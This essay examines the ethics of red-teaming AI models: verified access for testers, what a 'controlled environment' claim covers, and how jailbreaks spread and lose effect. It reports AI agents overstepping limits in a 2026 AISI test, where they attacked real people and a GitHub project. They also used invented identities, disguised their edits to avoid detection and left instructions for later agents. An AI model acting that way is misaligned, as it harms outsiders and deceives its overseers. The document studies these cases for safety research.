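new odds = old odds × (how often attackers have the feature ÷ how often genuine testers have it)

If half of each group says "I am an authorised tester", the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same. If half of the genuine testers hold a credential, and they are 100 times as likely to hold one as attackers are, the odds for someone with a credential fall to 1 to 900.

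| | Genuine testers | Attackers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| People who claim to be authorised | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |
| People who hold the credential | 4,500 | 5 | 0.1% |
| People who do not hold it | 4,500 | 995 | 18% |

A claim of good purpose could count against the person who makes it. Attackers have a strong reason to say whatever is known to work, while honest testers may ask their question without stating a purpose. If 10% of the people asking were attackers, and attackers made the claim twice as often as testers, about 18% of the people making it would be attackers.

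Even a credential this good does not justify removing every filter. Suppose the filters stop 99% of attackers. If all 10,000 people in the example faced the filters, 10 attackers would get through, or one per 1,000 people. If the 4,505 credential holders faced no filters, all five attackers among them would get through, or about one per 900 people. Attackers are 90 times rarer among credential holders, but each is 100 times more likely to succeed without filters, so the risk per person is slightly higher. This is a good argument for relaxing only the filters that interfere with holders' work, and for continuing to monitor their accounts.

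The factor of 100 is also an assumption, and real criminals can find ways to reduce it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If so, a developer that accepted past bounties as proof of good character would have counted these in the extortionist's favour. In the same group of cases, a criminal used an organisation's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other targets. Someone who steals a verified user's key may also get that user's relaxed filters.

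If theft and fraud left genuine testers only 10 times as likely as attackers to hold the credential, attackers would make up about 1.1% of holders, roughly ten times the earlier share. How quickly a developer notices and cancels a stolen credential may therefore matter as much as how carefully it checks applicants. A credential also usually shows who someone is, but not whether a system's owner has agreed to a particular test, and a qualified penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired them.

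### Honest testers without credentials

Verified access disadvantages honest people who lack a credential. In the example, 4,500 genuine testers have no credential, and attackers now make up 18% of their group instead of 10%. These testers have done nothing differently, but a developer has more reason to suspect them. If the developer refuses everyone without a credential, it turns away 4,500 honest people to stop 995 attackers.

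As more genuine testers obtain the credential, those without it come under more suspicion. If 90% of genuine testers held it, and they still held it 100 times as often as attackers, the people without it would be mostly attackers, 991 of them to 900 genuine testers. A developer could reasonably apply strict filters to that group, but the 900 genuine testers would have little chance of getting a model to treat them as honest.

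Researchers who can't get verified are likely to be people who work alone, live abroad or have no well-known employer. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an analysis published by the disclosure project disclose.io, makes this point about draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guidance suggests, among other things, giving "verified organizations" access to a model's ability to find software flaws before other users get it. Independent researchers would have to wait, however skilled they were.

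Safety filters can also hinder institutions. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests. They then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Hugging Face was the victim and was entitled to examine its own systems, but a company in an emergency may not have time to apply for verification.

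Requiring a credential probably excludes more legitimate users in some fields than in others. Most people with a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous viruses work in laboratories that can vouch for them, so the requirement may exclude fairly few. In software security, people have long found serious flaws while working from home, and the same requirement could exclude many of them.

Developers could reduce the burden on legitimate researchers without taking everyone at their word. Disclose.io asks them to publish what "vetted" means, so that people without an institutional affiliation can see how to qualify. Developers might accept a reference from an established researcher or a record of responsibly reported flaws, though the extortionist had also earned bounties, which is a reason not to rely on the record alone. They could also grant temporary access for a single investigation,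 which would have suited Hugging Face.

A developer could also verify the target of a test instead of the tester. The owner of a website can prove that they control it by placing a code on it, and could confirm in the same way that they have agreed to a test. The tester would not need a famous employer, and the permission could be limited to one system and a few days. Falsely claiming to work for a security firm would not have helped the group that Anthropic caught in 2025, because the group's targets would not have confirmed the test. However, the method works only for systems whose owner can consent, so it would not help a developer decide whom to trust with answers about biological weapons.

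## Controlled environments

Testers who publish dangerous findings often say that they worked in a "controlled environment". Readers can sometimes check this claim, because it is about what happened rather than what the testers intended. But people use the phrase for several different precautions, and a test may include only some of them. A university team in 2025 and a government institute in 2026 both described their tests as controlled, although something from each had reached the outside world.

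### Four claims in one phrase

A tester who calls an experiment controlled may mean any of the following:

1. The test touched no real system. Any attack went to equipment that the tester had set up for the purpose.
2. It involved nobody without their consent. No outsider received a message, appeared in an image or had to deal with the consequences.
3. The tester contained the outputs, so that only people who needed the harmful material could see it.
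4. The tester contained the method, so that outsiders did not get the prompts or tools they would need to repeat the test.

A laboratory might get a model to write a working computer virus on a machine with no network connection, then keep the virus on an encrypted disk. If the laboratory later prints the virus in a paper, the virus is no longer contained, however well the laboratory ran the test. If it prints only the prompt, readers can get the model to write new copies, which removes most of the benefit of locking away the original. In both cases the test itself was still isolated, but readers may use what they have learned to attack real systems.

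Checking a claim that a test's outputs and method were contained requires comparing it with everything the tester has released, including appendices, code and data. Theft or careless storage can also expose the outputs or method long after the test ends.

### Testing a public chatbot

A tester who runs a downloaded model on an offline computer can control the prompts, the model and its filters, the records of the conversation, and the systems the model can reach. Most public misuse demonstrations use a company's chatbot through an ordinary account, which gives the tester much less control. The tester chooses the prompts and decides what to do with their own copies of the answers, but the company runs the model, may keep its own record of the conversation, and can change the filters between one day's tests and the next. If account monitoring flags the conversation, an employee may read it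 and mistake a suicidal teenager invented for the test for a real one. A chatbot that can browse the web or send messages may also affect real systems.

The method is the hardest part to control, because anyone with an account may be able to send the same prompts. GAO used common bypass techniques in its covert test, so although it withheld its prompts, other people could probably find similar ones. When a chatbot gives harmful answers to simple requests, the weakness is already available to everyone. A tester who tries those requests therefore adds little danger, but they also can't contain the weakness and can only avoid making it easier to find.

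### A cyber test connected to the internet

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models as hacking agents. Each had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it used its access as a trusted partner to switch off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. It also connected the agents to the open internet, partly so they could download tools.

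AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and followed them.

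The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the test might have caught the agent days earlier.

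This test at least partly failed on all four counts. The agents reached a real project and real people, some of their harmful output left AISI's systems, and one of them published instructions for its successors. Anthropic had permitted tests of its own model but could not consent for the maintainer. Yet AISI twice called the test a "controlled evaluation". It also correctly stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, the isolated set of virtual machines on which it ran. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems from the agents, but it did not protect the public because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

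AISI accepted much of the blame for the set-up. It had allowed internet access since models were weaker and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. This mistake explains only part of the agents' behaviour, because they sometimes attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed.

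Anthropic first called for a "broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it published its own analysis, which put more of the responsibility on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs.

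Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test for AISI in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers repeatedly added a statement that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

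A tester therefore can't rely on the model to respect the boundary, even after explaining where it lies. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### A network connection nobody intended

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built all the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

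Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth case, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anyone who had asked in January whether the test was isolated would probably have been told, sincerely but wrongly, that it was. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as saying that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test immediately. Those systems may well have improved since January, but the earlier delay is a reason to want evidence.

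### The PromptLock upload

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University built experimental ransomware, software that steals or locks a victim's files and demands payment. Their program used a language model to write the attack code while it ran. They tested it on machines filled with planted files, used models that anyone can download, and restricted internet access to the server that ran the model. They state in *Ransomware 3.0* that they did this in a "controlled and isolated environment", never deployed what they generated beyond controlled test environments, and released no usable samples.

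A copy of the prototype left the laboratory before the paper appeared. Lead author Md Raz told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). VirusTotal is a website that scans files with many antivirus programs and lets security companies study the uploaded files. The researchers had not clearly marked the file as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

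Anton Cherepanov of the Slovak security company ESET found the file on the morning of 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) says that ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware later that day and named it PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned two days later that the ransomware was NYU's, which matches the paper's date of 28 August. ESET added a correction to its account on 3 September.

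ESET (2025) described PromptLock as probably a proof of concept or unfinished work, and said that nobody had seen it in an attack. It told CyberScoop the same at the time. Later retellings exaggerate ESET's mistake. iTnews, for example, writes that the company took the files for working ransomware made by criminals. ESET did not know who had made the program, and it still maintains that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

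The first two claims of containment appear to hold, since nobody has identified a victim. Whether the claim to have released no usable samples holds depends on what "usable" means. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that the program won't work outside a laboratory. But the file contained the prompts, and ESET learned enough from it to describe how it stole and encrypted data. A capable criminal could presumably have learned from it too. The paper also prints some prompts and generated code, although Raz told CyberScoop that the team had withheld many other materials in case attackers used them.

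Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because the publicity got people talking about defences. The team also learned that none of the major antivirus products had detected the program. These benefits may be real, but the researchers did not plan the publicity. A clear label would have prevented the confusion about where PromptLock came from, but once on VirusTotal the file would still have been outside the laboratory and beyond the researchers' control.

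### Phishing emails for consenting volunteers

In 2025, Reuters tested whether chatbots would write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or information, and whether the emails would fool older people. Carrier Management (2025) republished the investigation with a note on its methods. The reporters collected several dozen emails from five chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, then sent a selection to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California.

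A Harvard ethics committee approved the study, and every volunteer consented to take part in "a behavioral study on emails". This description did not tell them to expect a scam, because that would have spoiled the test. To limit the risk, the researchers made each link lead to a page explaining that the email was part of a study, and they took no money or bank details. If a volunteer had forwarded an email to a friend, the friend would presumably have reached the same harmless page.

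Twelve of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that the researchers sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% of the emails succeeded. This is the better figure to compare with the one Reuters quotes from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their employees with 5.8% of test emails. The volunteers may have been unusually careful because they knew they were in a study, but the reporters had chosen the most persuasive emails.

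The test met the first two conditions, and during the trial the emails went only to volunteers. The published article and paper then disclosed some of the outputs and much of the method. The article quotes several prompts and emails, the paper prints one of each in full, and Heiding and Lermen plan to release their code and data. The added danger is probably small, because the testers mostly used simple pretexts and the same prompt could fail in one conversation and work in the next. Former forced labourers also told Reuters that scam compounds in South-East Asia already used ChatGPT. Google said it had retrained Gemini after Reuters reported what the chatbot had written.

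### Reporters' own photographs

Consent is harder to arrange when the harmful output is a picture of a real person. In January 2026, X announced new limits on Grok's sexualised images of real people. Nine reporters tested these limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They gave Grok invented stories in which the people had not consented.

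The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In a second round in late January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

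Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something between the two rounds. If Grok was the same and the prompts were equally hard to refuse, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

The reporters used their own photographs, which confined the risk of humiliation to the team. Strangers' photographs could have produced much the same evidence, but each success would have humiliated someone who had no part in the test. The reporters also did not request nudity or explicit sex acts, which could have been illegal. They still could not fully control the outputs, because Grok made the images on its developer's systems and they could delete only their own copies. A reporter can accept that risk for themselves, but an editor should make sure that colleagues feel free to refuse.

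### Details that support a claim of control

Since readers can't inspect a laboratory, they can look for specific statements that someone else could check. The examples in the table are invented.

| Detail | A statement that says little | A statement someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | "We used a sandbox." | "The test machines could reach only the model's server. We tried 20 other addresses before the test, and all of them failed." |
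| Targets | "We attacked test systems." | "We built all six target computers and describe them in the appendix." |
| Consent | "Participants agreed to take part." | "Forty adults signed the attached form. We told all of them the real purpose within a week." |
| Storage | "We kept the outputs secure." | "The outputs are on one encrypted disk, which two of the authors can open." |
| Deletion | "We will delete sensitive material." | "We will delete the outputs on 1 March and keep only the scores. The chatbot's developer may keep its own copies." |
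| Independent oversight | "We followed ethical guidelines." | "The university's ethics committee approved the plan on 4 May and will confirm this on request." |

The most important details of a controlled environment depend on the test. Limits on network access are crucial when testing an agent that can run software, while how the output is stored and deleted matters more when a chatbot has written a weapon recipe. For CSAM, secure storage does not make up for a lack of legal permission to create the material.

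Even careful studies omit some details about their ethical safeguards. Heiding and Lermen explain how they obtained consent and approval, but not how they stored the records of who had clicked or when they would delete them. They mention an explanatory page only for volunteers who clicked, so it is unclear whether the others learned that the emails were fake scams. Raz and colleagues refer to "strict institutional ethical guidelines" but do not name anyone who reviewed their work.

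Independent oversight is most useful when the reviewer can examine the test itself as well as the plan. Harvard's committee reviewed the phishing study in advance, so it could have stopped a design that put volunteers at risk. After its incident, AISI said it intended to have METR review it independently, which could establish what had gone wrong but came too late to protect the maintainer. A committee that read the plan for the tests in which Claude reached the internet by mistake might well have approved it, because the plan was for a simulation with no internet connection, and finding the error required someone to try the connection before the test began.

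## Harms that the safeguards leave in place

A test may still hurt someone even if the tester isolates the machines, works only with willing volunteers and locks away the outputs. For example, readers may learn something dangerous from the published result, or the tester may sleep badly after weeks of getting a model to write abuse.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Four of the types he lists apply to jailbreaks and their outputs:

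- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A correct weapon recipe from a chatbot would be another example.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea without the details. A skilled reader may only need to know that an approach is possible.
- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at something that is already public. An attacker has countless options, and a publication can show which are worth trying.
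- An **evocation hazard** comes from the way someone presents the information. A vivid account can affect a reader when a dry summary of the same facts would not.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard deliberately excludes false information, so it doesn't cover a fabricated sexual image of a real person or a test result that misleads people about a model. He also doesn't estimate how common or serious each hazard is, which would require evidence from other sources.

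### How a method spreads

If a jailbreak leads to an attack, the victims are usually people who had nothing to do with the test. The risk to them depends heavily on whether people who see a working attack copy it. Some of the best evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model to guard a virtual bank account and try to break into other players' accounts with prompt injections, text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Prompt injections differ from jailbreaks for dangerous content, but both are text that anyone can copy.

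The game shows players the full text of every attack against them so that they can improve their defences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They compared the attacks each player received with similar ones circulating at the same time that never reached that player. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the matched attacks.

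Seeing the attacks also seems to have helped players defend themselves. Owners returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins, but when they did, they changed their defence 78% of the time. Attacks of the same family then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against that player, relative to other defenders, though this estimate is based on only 203 break-ins. The repairs were incomplete, since the exact text used in the break-in still worked in 36% of later attempts, down from 86%.

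Reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking others. Of the 3,244 players who attacked, only six began with a text they had received. The records therefore gave existing attackers a better tool but led very few players to start attacking. The 10% figure probably doesn't apply to readers of a published jailbreak, because the game allowed and rewarded attacks, while most people who read about a bomb recipe don't want to build a bomb.

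Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools could describe an attack without showing its full text. Withholding the text would stop players copying an attack letter for letter, which accounted for 64% of the reuse, but the idea might still spread. Players were about as likely to try a different version of an attack that nearly worked as of one that succeeded.

### How long published jailbreaks keep working

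*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreaks from online communities on successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. On a later version, about 71% of the prompts, including some that had been among the most effective, succeeded less than 10% of the time. That version refused even to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked the prompts themselves. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

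Later studies also found that old jailbreaks tend to succeed less often on new models. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published methods on 12 models, and success rates generally fell as the models got newer. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks that people shared online, about 43% of which first appeared on the chat platform Discord. The Discord jailbreaks succeeded in 3.9% of attempts against Claude models and 1.6% against OpenAI's.

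Published jailbreaks usually become much less useful once developers update their models, but a few keep working much longer. The studies behind this finding measured whether the prompts still worked, not how many people still used them. Someone running an old model on their own computer can also keep using a jailbreak that no longer works on any new model.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

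In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from software security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers should not assume the same holds for their own work.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers only if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, if more people start working on a solution, and if a good solution exists and can reach everyone who needs it.

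Software flaws do well on most of these points. Attackers may find the flaw on their own, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the systems one building at a time.

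Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits useful social habits. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Their analysis covers only security, so openness might still be worthwhile for other reasons.

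A jailbreak of a model on the developer's own servers is more like a software flaw than a master key, because other people may well find it and one update to the filter protects every user. But such repairs are often incomplete, so a detailed account may still help attackers after the fix. On balance, the framework supports reporting the jailbreak privately, then publishing it without the exact prompt.

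When anyone can download a model, the developer can't update every copy, so publishing a prompt that gets past the model's refusals has little defensive value. The prompt gives little to people who can remove the refusals by retraining the model, but it helps the many more people who can only type a prompt. A warning that the refusals fail, without the prompt, could still help a company decide whether to use the model.

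For both kinds of model, publishing a dangerous output such as a correct toxin recipe would help attackers more than defenders, because the recipe contains little information about how to repair the filter.

Researchers sometimes justify publishing by arguing that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good reply to someone racing to publish a new jailbreak. They also apply the rule to the argument that a paper adds little to what is already public, but it is less convincing there. Nobody can withdraw a method that has been public for years, so leaving it out of a paper may protect no one.

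### Weaknesses that nobody reports

Keeping quiet about a jailbreak can also harm people, who may never know that someone could have warned the developer. Attackers can find the weakness on their own and use it until the developer fixes it.

Tensor Trust players often discovered attacks independently. In about 48% of successful hijacks (attacks that made the model grant access directly), the attacker was the first to send the text and had not received a related one. Some of those players may have picked up ideas outside the game. When a defence stayed the same after a break-in, later attacks of the same family succeeded 55% of the time.

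A low weekly risk that a criminal discovers a particular jailbreak adds up if the jailbreak goes unreported for months. Suppose the risk is 2% a week, a figure invented for illustration. If a tester reports the jailbreak and the developer fixes it in four weeks, the chance that a criminal finds it before the fix is about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). If nobody reports it for 26 weeks, the chance rises to about 41%.

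This is an argument for telling the developer, which doesn't require publication.

### Attention drawn to a weakness

A demonstration that contains no usable detail can still help an attacker by showing that a particular model is worth attacking. Tensor Trust gives some indirect evidence for this. When the same attack text reached several players, those it had beaten were roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to reuse it than those who had fended it off, depending on the comparison. Both groups had the text, so the main difference was that one group had seen it work. Seeing it work affected which attack players chose but made almost no difference to whether they went on to attack anyone.

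*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) examined how jailbreaks became popular during 2023 on a website where people shared and voted on prompts. In its model of daily use, a few prompts spread until they dominated, partly because the model assumed that inexperienced users favour prompts with many votes. Nobody seems to have measured how many attackers turn to an AI model because a newspaper reported its failure.

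Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy can also attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it. A tester who announces that a prompt is "too dangerous to print" may similarly encourage people to look for it. It's probably better to leave the prompt out and explain why briefly and plainly.

### People in fabricated images

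When a tester gets a model to make a sexual image of a real person, the harm falls on the person shown. They may be humiliated to learn that the image exists, even if only the tester has seen it. The developer may still have a copy, and publishing the image lets more people see it. Blurring the face helps less if friends can recognise the person from the original photograph, their clothes or the caption.

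Testers can avoid harming strangers by using their own photographs, as Reuters' reporters did with Grok. They could also use invented faces, but some filters may treat photographs of real people differently, so the results might not apply to real people.

There seems to be no study of people whose photographs testers used without asking, so the size of this harm is unknown. The lack of studies is a weak reason to discount the harm, because people can't report images they don't know exist.

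### Distress to testers and contractors

Testers also bear some of the harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many employers and acquaintances regard as inferior. The volunteers spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this stereotype and judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

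Participants' distress and negative emotions rose, with effect sizes of about 1, which psychologists usually call large. They also became more conscious of stigma and felt worse about how others saw their group, though their personal self-esteem did not measurably change. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. Yet 14 thought the session was too short, and in interviews participants described a sense of purpose in protecting others from biased AI.

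The study had no comparison group, and its questionnaires measured only the immediate effect. Testers who try to elicit stereotypes about their own group may also find the work more upsetting than testers who ask about chemistry. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a less careful study might have produced worse reactions.

There is less evidence about people who do this work for a living. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or deliberately elicit harmful content, but only nine were red-teamers. They also interviewed 22 people, including seven red-teamers. Some described intrusive thoughts, constant wariness and moral injury, which is the guilt or shame of acting against one's own values. People who were good at getting a model to produce abuse could feel worse about themselves for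 succeeding. Average sleep quality in the survey was between fair and good, and nightmares were rare.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue that red-teaming can hurt people in a way that moderation does not. A moderator reviews what others have made, while a red-teamer may have to play a racist or an abuser to get the model to respond. They compare this role-play with acting and with experiments in which people became stressed after giving electric shocks to a virtual character they knew was unreal. These comparisons make the risk plausible but can't show how many red-teamers become ill. Pendse and colleagues list nightmares among red-teamers' symptoms, citing Zhang's study and a newspaper account, although Zhang's survey found few nightmares. They acknowledge that red-teamers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

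*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that success depends on finding increasingly harmful material, so the job rewards people for producing material that upsets them. Some protections for the public may add to the strain. A non-disclosure agreement can stop a contractor from talking about distressing work, and limiting access to the outputs may leave a few people to read all of them.

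Employers can offer counselling, shorter shifts and the right to refuse a topic. Everyone in Zhang's survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee found it easier to work from a prepared list of prompts, because they had not thought of the prompts themselves. Hobbyists and independent researchers may have none of this support, whether or not a developer has authorised their work.

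### Readers at risk of self-harm

A demonstration about suicide can harm some of the people it is meant to protect. The closest evidence comes from research on news coverage of real deaths. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined 20 studies in its main analyses. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported that a celebrity had died by suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

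General reporting about suicide had no clear effect, although this result came from only five studies with a median follow-up of one day. However, a later study of one Tokyo emergency centre, *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting*, found more admissions of suicidal patients in the week after ordinary newspaper reports. Admissions fell after reports about younger people, so the effect seems to depend on the story.

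The novelty of a method may matter too. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) cites earlier research suggesting that reports of a new method increase its use, while reports of a familiar one seem not to unless a celebrity used it. Quoting a chatbot that suggests an unusual method to a simulated teenager could therefore be more dangerous than quoting one that repeats common knowledge.

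None of these studies measured the effect of publishing a chatbot's answers. Readers may identify less with a story about a simulated teenager than with one about a celebrity's death, but a transcript can contain more detail and more encouragement than a news report. The cases are similar enough to justify following journalists' existing rules.

International guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention advise journalists not to describe the suicide method or the details of any note, and to tell readers where to find help and how other people have coped. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries and found that reports were about a third more likely to leave out the method after such guidelines appeared. Only three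 of the studies measured deaths, too few to show whether the guidelines saved lives.

A campaign group loses little by withholding the text of a suicide note written by a chatbot, since parents can learn that the filter failed without reading it.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A wrong result can cause harm even if it contains no dangerous information. A false alarm hurts the developer's reputation and may frighten people away from a useful product. If the developer tightens its filters in response, ordinary users get more refusals, as they did after the dispute over Fable 5. False reassurance hurts people who rely on a filter that doesn't work.

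Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how easily scoring can overstate an attack's success. They tried eight types of attack on three small downloadable models, using 50 harmful requests. One type succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the test looked only for stock refusal phrases. The figure fell to 2.7% when another AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 selected answers from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

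In the same study, one model refused all 50 requests when the researchers made each request once, without any jailbreak. When they repeated each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer under the stricter scoring. The true share is uncertain because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and the researchers had not checked the AI judge against human ratings of harm. But a single round of refusals was clearly a poor guide to how the model would respond to a persistent user.

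A model can also look safe because it isn't very capable. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes resisted attacks better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions in the attacks. A developer who mistook this for a strong filter could make the model more capable and find that the attacks then succeed.

### Whether a demonstration is an incident

The OECD runs a monitor that sorts AI news into categories, including incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might occur. In July 2025 the security company NeuralTrust announced that it had jailbroken Grok 4 two days after its release. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* lists the demonstration as an incident.

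The OECD uses AI to generate its monitor's explanations and tells readers not to report them as the official views of the OECD or its members. The explanation for Grok 4 describes the harm first as "the potential for injury" and then as "realized harm". The monitor also classes a GPT-5 jailbreak as an incident, although according to the entry, injury depends on someone acting on the instructions. Another entry classed as an incident covers a test of 25 models in which researchers got past the filters 62% of the time. The harm is listed there as psychological, but no victim is identified.

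If a researcher gets a chatbot to write instructions for a petrol bomb, reads them and deletes them, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off, unless reading them distressed the researcher. The test only revealed a weakness that already existed. Publishing the instructions would create a new danger, but that is a separate act, and many testers don't do it.

Producing the output can itself be harmful. A sexual image of a real person can wrong that person as soon as it exists, and creating CSAM is generally a crime. An AI agent can also harm outsiders during a test, as AISI's agents nearly did. Most harmful text, though, is more accurately called a hazard than a harm.

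Demonstrations can be recorded as hazards. They belong in a public record because a product sold as safe has failed, and the record should not wait until somebody gets hurt. Someone might give the same reasons for calling them incidents, but mixing hazards with incidents makes the record less useful. If researchers ran twice as many tests next year, the number of incidents could rise even if AI injured fewer people, and a developer that welcomed outside testing could look more dangerous than one that discouraged it.

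### What five safeguards do about each harm

Each column of the table covers one safeguard on its own, assuming it works as intended. "Permission" means the developer's permission, and "containment" means keeping the prompts and outputs from everyone who doesn't need them. "Redaction" means leaving dangerous or identifying details out of a publication. The embargo column includes the private report to the developer that starts the embargo.

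| Harm, and who bears it | Permission | Disclaimer | Containment | Redaction | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous fact spreads (possible victims of an attack) | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Reduces | Leaves, after a delay |
| A jailbreak spreads, for a model the developer can update (possible victims) | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Reduces | Reduces |
| A jailbreak spreads, for a model anyone can download (possible victims) | Leaves | Leaves | Removes | Reduces | Leaves, after a delay |
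| Attackers notice a weak model (its users and possible victims) | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves, if the tester announces the failure | Reduces, if the model's name is left out | Reduces, if a fix comes first |
| A fabricated image shows a real person (that person) | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
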